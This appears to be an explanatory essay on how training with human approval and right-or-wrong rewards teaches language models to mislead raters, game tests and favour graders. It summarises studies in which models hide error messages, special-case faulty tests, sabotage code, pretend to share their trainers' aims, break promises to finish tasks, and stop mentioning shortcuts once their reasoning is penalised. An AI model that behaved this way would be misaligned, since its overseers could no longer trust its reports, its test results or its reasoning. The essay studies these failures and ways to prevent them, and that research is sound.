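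Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that much of this came from faults in the set-up. They inspected the code for the question-answering task and found that the reward models never saw the passage. The model in training saw fewer than 500 tokens of it, which for about 87% of questions didn't contain enough information to find the answer. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could increase its reward mainly by sounding convincing. All three accept that training on human approval can teach a model to mislead, and Carroll also co-led the work on simulated users.

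Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and showing the full passage to both the model and its judge. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but again removed most of the text, accuracy stayed close to chance. In their reproduction of the original set-up, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but with the newer model it no longer did, so the missing text wasn't the only reason for the original result.

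This criticism greatly weakens the experiment as evidence about ordinary training. It doesn't explain the human verdicts, because those people could read the passage and still approved more wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the tests with people. They found a milder version of the same fault in the programming task, where it cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

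### A robot hand in front of a ball

A 2017 case shows the cause more simply. OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp an object, using the same method of comparing video clips that taught the backflip. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object. The hand appeared to be holding the object, so the evaluators approved.

Suppose that early in training the hand grasps the object in 1 attempt out of 100 and happens to block the view of it in another 10. If both look like a grasp to the evaluator, 10 of the 11 approvals go to failed attempts. Training then mostly strengthens the movement that blocks the view. Reward can therefore produce behaviour that fools the evaluator even though nobody, including the robot, intended it.

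Collecting more answers wouldn't help. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but here evaluators make the same mistake every time they see the same picture. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth.

### Two ways to look better than the best policy

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) develop a general theory of this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. A rater sees only part of what happened, such as a video from one angle or a log that omits some of a program's actions. She uses this to form a belief about the rest, and her answer depends on how good the attempt seems given that belief. Training that ignores the gap between her belief and reality favours the policy that looks best to her.

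For each attempt, her *overestimation error* is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. Her *underestimation error* is the amount by which the true value exceeds the apparent one, or zero if it doesn't. Compared with the policy that is truly best, a learned policy can then fail in two ways:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy looks better to the rater and increases her average overestimation.
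- *Overjustification* means that the policy is truly worse but reduces her average underestimation.

Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrates both deceptive inflation and overjustification in Filan's podcast episode *33*. When his parents told him to clean the house, he could sweep the dirt under the sofa, which is deceptive inflation. He could also keep carrying his broom through the living room so that they would see him working, which is overjustification because it slows the cleaning and gets in the way of the television. Emmons says that neither definition requires a learner to understand or intend the effect on the rater, because trial and error is enough to produce either behavior.

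In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a program installs software while a person reads its log. Suppose the installation works half the time. A success is worth 10, a failure −5, a failure with its error message hidden −6, and doing nothing 0. When the person sees no message, she thinks it equally likely that the program hid a failure or didn't try, so silence seems to her to be worth 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0 = −3.

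| | After a success | After a failure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show errors: true value | 10 | −5 | 2.5 |
| Show errors: apparent value | 10 | −5 | 2.5 |
| Hide errors: true value | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Hide errors: apparent value | 10 | −3 | 3.5 |

Hiding errors lowers the true average from 2.5 to 2 but raises the apparent average to 3.5. The person's average overestimation rises from 0 to 1.5, so this is deceptive inflation. Hiding errors no longer raises the apparent average once she thinks there is more than a 5/6 chance that silence hides a failure, because silence then looks worse to her than an honest error message.

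But suspicion can cause overjustification. In another example, a program can install an optional package quietly, in which case the log reports only failures. It can also produce a long log that the person finds annoying, or skip the package. A quiet success is worth 5, a success with a long log 4, a failure −1 and skipping 0. The installation again works half the time. The table shows how each policy looks to a person who thinks silence means success 10% of the time, and to one who thinks so 90% of the time:

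| Policy | True average | Apparent average, suspicious person | Apparent average, trusting person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with a long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip it | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The suspicious person values silence at only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the policy with the long log looks best to her. That policy removes her average underestimation of 2.25 but lowers the true value from 2 to 1.5, which is overjustification. The trusting person values silence at 4.5. This case is deceptive inflation again, because the program does best by skipping the package and letting her assume that all went well.

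In this example, the quiet installation does not look best at any level of trust, because a successful quiet installation leaves the same log as skipping the package, while trying to install it also risks a visible failure.

Lang and colleagues prove that these two kinds of failure are unavoidable in a certain sense. Suppose that the policy that looks best isn't truly best, that the truly best policy doesn't look best, and that the same events always produce the same view. The learned policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The main step is short. For any policy,

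apparent value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation.

The learned policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger. This gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the learned policy must lead to more overestimation or less underestimation. The result also applies to DPO, which learns from the same judgements.

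The theory assumes that the rater doesn't know which policy produced what she sees. If she knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, she could work out its true value without looking at the log. Real raters can sometimes reason a little about the policy, for example by becoming suspicious of a model after they catch it hiding an error.

### Showing raters more, or helping them to check

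Adding the white lines is the simplest remedy, and it worked for that robot. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues supports the same approach for text, since accuracy rose once the model and its judge could both read the passage. However, the judge was a reward model, not a person. Wen and colleagues also trained a model on true correctness. It gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

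Full information is expensive, because judging true correctness usually takes experts without a time limit. As a compromise, Lang and colleagues mention combining a few well-informed judgements with many cheap ones. This won't help much when the rater lacks the necessary skill, since she can have every line of a mathematical proof in front of her and still miss the mistake.

Another approach is to have AI systems help raters check answers. They can divide a task into smaller parts, write test cases, criticise an answer or debate one another in front of the rater. In 2024, Wen and colleagues noted that most research on such help hadn't tested it against errors that mislead people, which are the ones raters most need help with. The filters in the experiments with simulated users, a related case, were better at catching open lies than subtle steering.

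Checking the model's internal activity instead of its answers can also fail. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had almost perfectly detected planted faults in another model's programs. It did little better than chance on programs from their own model, which had become misleading during training. Tests on planted faults can therefore overstate how well a detector will work.

### Modelling what the rater believes

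A developer can also leave the rater's view as it is and interpret her answers differently. If she approves of the robot because she believes it is holding the ball, the training program can credit her approval to "holding the ball" rather than to the movement she saw. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of the installation examples, using a simulated rater and giving the program her exact beliefs. Ordinary training produced the wrong policy in all four. Training that accounted for her beliefs produced the best policy in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

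It failed in the remaining case because the judgements didn't contain enough information. A success looked the same whether or not the program would have hidden an error, so the rater's answers couldn't show how she would value the two separately. The program could give a very high value to "success with errors hidden" and still predict all her answers correctly. This is the identifiability problem again, but the remaining uncertainty was mostly harmless in the comparisons of full clips, whereas here it can change which policy seems best.

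Nobody can list a real person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe those beliefs with a limited number of features, such as whether the robot is holding the ball and whether it has scratched the ball. They model the person's rating as the sum of the features' values, each multiplied by how strongly the person believes the feature is present.

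Suppose she rates an attempt 1 when she believes the robot is holding an undamaged ball, and 0.4 when she believes the ball is scratched. Holding the ball is then worth 1 and a scratch −0.6. A program that has these values can rate an attempt 0 when the hand is only in front of the ball, even if she would have approved of it. But if she thought every held ball was scratched, she would rate them all 0.4, and the program couldn't separate the two values. Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about the examples vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur.

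The program still needs a model of her beliefs and a way to detect what really happened. Lang and Forré prove that it doesn't need her exact features, as long as its own features can express hers. They suggest taking these from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already contain most of the concepts people use. They haven't tested this experimentally.

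## Right-or-wrong rewards for reasoning models, and what the models learned from them

When a program can check the answer to a question, developers don't need a human rater, who could be misled. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with a stored one. For a coding task, it runs the model's code against tests. The reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Developers call this *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) and use it to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The program applies the same standard every time, so these cases show the effect of training on a one-bit signal without the inconsistency of human raters.

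### Eight answers to one question

In GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model writes several answers to the same question and the training program scores them against one another. Each answer's score is

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer scores 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Other results give other scores:

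| Right answers out of 8 | Score of each right answer | Score of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

The group's average serves the same purpose as the baseline in the four-action example. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. Without that division, a single right answer out of eight would score 0.875, not much more than the 0.75 each would score if two were right.

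If all eight answers to a question are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a question 1% of the time will get all eight answers wrong about 92% of the time. Most of the learning therefore comes from questions the model solves sometimes.

Here too, every token in an answer gets the same score. If the model makes a mistake halfway through, corrects it and reaches the right final answer, training makes the mistake more likely too. If it spends a paragraph considering how to cheat, then decides against it and answers correctly, that paragraph also gets +1.73.

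### Rewards that ignore the right answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much of the improvement depends on the reward being correct. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with GRPO and changed only the rule for giving a 1. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. After 300 training steps, it had gained:

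| Answers that earned a 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Those that matched the true answer | 29.1 |
| Those that matched the most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| Those that matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Those that gave a final answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues took the questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded only that answer. They suggest that many of these answers were nearly correct, so the reward still went to mostly sound reasoning. The model also had to finish its working and state an answer properly to earn the reward.

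The gains from random rewards are harder to explain. Most of the rewarded answers may well have been right, but so may most of the penalised ones, and GRPO's scores add up to zero in every group. Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers changed how fast the model learned but led to similar gains. At 0.1%, more than 99% of groups of eight would contain no reward, so the model would learn nothing from them. When no answers were rewarded, the model didn't change, as the formula predicts.

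Random or wrong rewards mostly failed to help other models. Versions of Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 barely improved, and some got worse.

### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues looked for something that Qwen2.5-Math could already do and the other models couldn't. They found that 65% of its answers contained Python code followed by a predicted output, although it couldn't run code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with only 28% for answers in ordinary language. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%.

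If each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, this shift would have raised the overall score to

0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28 = 59.5%.

That is a gain of 10 points, about half the gain from random rewards. The calculation is rough because the model may have used code mainly on problems suited to code.

An experiment by Shao and colleagues gives better evidence that code itself helps. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%, and that of a Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%. These two models had no useful coding habit for training to strengthen.

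Code explains only part of the effect. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the reward for wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500. They suspect that training also strengthened other useful habits, such as not repeating text.

Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits, which Shao and colleagues attribute to *clipping*, a part of GRPO that limits how far each token's probability can move during the updates from one batch of answers. Suppose the limit is 20% of the token's starting probability in either direction. A token that starts at 10% then has limits of 8% and 12%. Above 12%, rewards can no longer push its probability up but can still push it down, so random rewards tend to bring it back. A token that starts at 90% has an upper limit of 108%, which it can never reach, so only its lower limit of 72%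 matters. Below 72%, rewards can no longer push its probability down. On balance, random rewards therefore favour what the model already does most.

When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the steady improvement disappeared. But runs without clipping varied a lot, and some improved or got worse by chance, so this test is not conclusive. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism open. In the revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping and add that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models need not reflect a real improvement in ability.

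### Had the model already seen the test?

Another explanation is that Qwen's pretraining data included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?*, a 2025 study, tested whether models could complete each MATH-500 problem from its first 60%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of training with faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a new test that could not have been in either model's training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

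Shao and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, which came out after the models' training data ended, rewards that didn't use true answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and rewards based on true answers did clearly better.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) raises the question of why a model that has memorised the answers wouldn't already do well before training. From a study of the layers in Qwen's network, it argues that the training activates shortcuts to memorised material. Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B still solved familiar problems when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in them. It stopped using code when they rewrote the same problem as a different story, which suggests that it had memorised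 types of problem along with ways to solve them.

Its starting score may also have been too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat format substantially lowered the base Qwen models' scores, and that the version of Qwen2.5-Math already trained to follow instructions gained little from the same rewards. Shao and colleagues found that even a prompt of meaningless placeholder text could raise the score a good deal. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that *Spurious Rewards* and similar papers measured their gains from understated starting scores. They argue that training meant to improve reasoning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no extra training.

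Neither memorised tests nor Qwen's peculiarities explain all the later evidence. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that researchers have found Qwen's memorised problems only in test sets, not in training sets. It argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over different answers. *Checking the Checkers* lists a third explanation, that gains depend on how strong the model already is. On this account, clipping has too small an effect to provide a signal, and other model families can gain too.

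*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) reports a large gain for OLMo 2, one of the model families that hadn't benefited before. Each training input was an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem, and the rewards were coin tosses. One version of the model rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on a separate test. The outcome was very different when the researchers left out the instruction and used only the random tokens. The 68.5% is the highest result, and results can vary between runs when rewards are random, so it isn't necessarily typical.

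*Checking the Checkers* calls the question open, because the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping. The explanations are also compatible, since a model could have memorised problems and also have a useful habit that it doesn't use often enough. In every explanation, the model's ability came from earlier training. Qwen improved with a signal that carried no information about the right answers, so a higher score after training doesn't show that the model learned from its rewards.

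### Honest answers that taught cheating

When rewards are random, the model falls back on its habits. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and colleagues tried the opposite case, approving only answers the trainer wanted. The idea came from Alex Turner. His view, discussed in the comparison with the clicker game, is that reward strengthens whatever was happening inside the model beforehand.

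Azarbal and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini small coding problems with some tests, one of which was wrong. For example, a test might require the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20. To pass it, the model would have to *special-case* its program by writing in the expected output for that particular input. The researchers counted this as a hack.

They first asked for solutions with instructions that encouraged special-casing, and the model hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers per problem, kept only honest ones and checked them with another language model. They also read through many of the remaining 146 by hand and removed two or three hacks that the other model had missed. Then they trained GPT-4o-mini to imitate these honest answers in two ways:

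- With the original instructions still in place, the model hacked less often after training.
- With the encouraging instructions removed, it hacked significantly more often than before, on new problems of exactly the same kind.

The approved answers were identical in both cases. What differed was the request they appeared to be answering.

The reasoning in these answers explains much of this. Half of the answers mentioned the tests, 32% stated an aim of passing them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In the answer about the smallest number, the model considered adding a condition to get round the faulty test, but then wrote a correct program. Training reinforced both the correct program and the reasoning about getting round the test.

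The size of each effect depends on what is new to the model. When a model learns to imitate examples, the average push towards a feature is roughly the share of examples that have it minus the model's own probability of producing it. Take the 50% that mention tests, and suppose the model mentions them 50% of the time with the encouraging instructions and 5% without. Suppose also that it is honest 72% of the time with them and 90% without:

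| Instructions during training | Push towards mentioning tests | Push towards an honest program |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 | 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 |
| Removed | 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 | 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 |

The model learns mostly to be honest when the instructions are in place, but otherwise it learns mostly to reason about tests. Models that reason about passing tests are more likely to cheat on them.

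The results with other models fit this account. The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot and so could learn more honesty from them. In every model, removing the instructions led to more hacking than keeping them. This pattern across models also makes it unlikely that the examples carried only a hidden trait of GPT-4o-mini, since such traits pass mainly between copies of the same model.

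Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on the honest examples without the instructions produced nearly as much hacking as training on hacks alone. One reader objected that this comparison is misleading because the training on hacks kept the encouraging instructions, so the model could learn just to do as it was told. Others pointed out that nobody had tried training on the programs without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning causes the effect. The experiment covered only one kind of coding task, including a multiple-choice version, and its training set was small. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today, since developers don't normally write answers under one set of instructions and train on them under another.

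Turner counted the result as a success for his view of reward. Another commenter distinguished two claims. The first, that training makes a written line of reasoning more likely if it led to an approved answer, is clearly true. The second, that training strengthens the internal process that produced those words, is less certain, because a different process could be the easiest way to make the same words more likely. The experiment tests the first claim, but Turner's original argument was closer to the second.

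### Permission to take the shortcut

In a larger experiment, Hubinger and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and Redwood Research, looked at what else a model learns when it is rewarded for cheating. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or by training it on documents that described them. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic uses to train its products.

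The preparation mattered because training can't reinforce behavior the model never tries. *Checking the Checkers* notes that Llama-3.1-8B resisted learning to hack even after researchers prepared it, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

Hubinger and colleagues' model learned to hack, and its bad behaviour then spread well beyond coding tests. It cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its trainers' aims. As a coding assistant, it attempted sabotage, including in the study's own code. Safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, so good results on such tests can't show that the problem is gone. Because the researchers gave the model knowledge of cheating, the study doesn't show how often this would happen without that preparation.

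One explanation is that the model learned two things from its rewards: how to cheat on the tests, and that it is the kind of system that does what its developers don't want. *Inoculation prompting* is meant to separate them. During training, the developer tells the model that cheating is allowed, or even asks for it, and then removes this instruction when people use the model. Because the model is following instructions when it cheats in training, it may learn how to cheat without also learning that it acts against its developers' wishes.

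Højmark and colleagues review three 2025 studies of the method, including the Anthropic one, and say that it can partly prevent the wider misbehaviour by narrowing the gap between what developers intend and what they reward. They also cite a 2026 study in which the method still led to undesirable generalisation. Even with the method, the model may still take the shortcut, and someone has to know about the shortcut in advance to permit it.

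Azarbal describes a related method called *recontextualisation*, which reverses the experiment with honest answers. The model writes its answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, and the developer then trains it on those answers under more tolerant instructions. By the arithmetic above, this should push the model towards careful behaviour in situations where it would otherwise be less careful.

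The experiment with honest answers is the clearest evidence that instructions change what a model learns, because the researchers trained on the same 146 answers in both conditions. Inoculation prompting suggests that developers can also use this effect to their advantage. The reward is accurate about the behaviour it measures in both cases. A yes-or-no reward can confirm that a program is correct, or that it passed the tests, but not why the model wrote it that way.

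### When training acts on the written reasoning

A developer might want to penalise any reasoning about cheating. Google analysed an existing small training run to estimate what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

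The 61% fall was in suspicious words, not in shortcuts. A developer who searched the reasoning for those words would have seen a large improvement, even though signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that number also rose by 26%, the shortcuts it didn't mention in its reasoning would have risen from 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly would have fallen from 89 to 80.

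GRPO's formula shows how this can happen. Suppose four of eight answers take a shortcut that passes the tests, and the other four fail. Two of the four shortcut answers discuss the shortcut openly, and a penalty for doing so cancels their reward. The two silent ones now score +1.73, while the two open ones score −0.58, the same as the failures. Training therefore favours both taking the shortcut and not mentioning it. In the installation example, the program that hid its error messages gained in the same way, because the judge could react only to what she saw.

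Google also examined a comparable run in which the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning. The model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions. The run was small and not part of any product, so the exact percentages may not carry over to large models.

### Does the model have the grader in mind?

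A model can earn high rewards without knowing what produces them, as the CoinRun agent did, though Cotra expects more capable models to work it out. Behaviour in training usually can't show which goal a model has learned. If the grader rewards correct code, a model whose goal is to help the user and one whose goal is to please the grader will both write correct code.

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believes about its grader to see whether its behaviour changed accordingly. The method builds on earlier work, including a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues in which a model learned from documents what reward models score highly. That model then behaved in ways it expected a reward model to score highly, including ways that training had not reinforced.

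The new study used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. For each choice, the researchers took these steps:

1. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones.
2. They had it write a second set with the preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
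4. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often each used double quotation marks.

If the two copies differ in the direction of the grader's preference, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The two preferences must conflict because a helpful model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader wants, as Højmark and colleagues saw in early versions of the test. They used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and give the answer they think will look good.

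To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version favoured. On three other sets of tasks, it was wrong about the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this version had learned its preference least well.

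They then tested four stages of a capability-only training run of OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The shift toward the grader was clear on some sets of tasks but small and uncertain on others.

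The most worrying result is about honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without it. One copy had learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke its promise. To compare gaps fairly when some rates are close to 0% or 100%, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate *p* to *log-odds*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the last column gives the difference on that scale:

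| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version had broken its promise nearly as often before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest, but it might not stay honest if it thought nobody was grading it. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

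Training on hacks strengthens this tendency. Højmark and colleagues studied models that others had trained to cheat on tests. They measured how far, on average, the models shifted towards the grader's preference when choosing whether to build a list in one line or in a loop. With this training, the shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. This may explain part of what the Anthropic researchers saw, because a model that has learned to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly has less reason to do the task properly elsewhere.

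Other evidence comes from models' reasoning and internal activity. On tests designed to bring out the tendency, the o3 versions wrote about their graders in 30–32% of attempts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In one example, which the researchers chose because it was striking, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model gave an even number.

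Such cases may not show up in a model's written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on its own models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of considering a grader that neither the prompt nor its reasoning mentioned. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. This is stronger evidence than a mention in the text, because it shows the model was using the representation to earn reward.

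These findings support Cotra's expectation for some models, but they don't show that right-or-wrong rewards always have this effect. In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its right-or-wrong training, and didn't find the effect. The amount of training, the tasks or the pretraining could explain the difference, but two models aren't enough to tell. The random-reward experiments had already shown how misleading results on one family of models can be about another.

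The day before, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposed a way to study such differences. It gives a formula for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common. Researchers could use such a measure to ask whether attention to the grader grew in a particular training run because it earned reward or because it accompanied something else that did.
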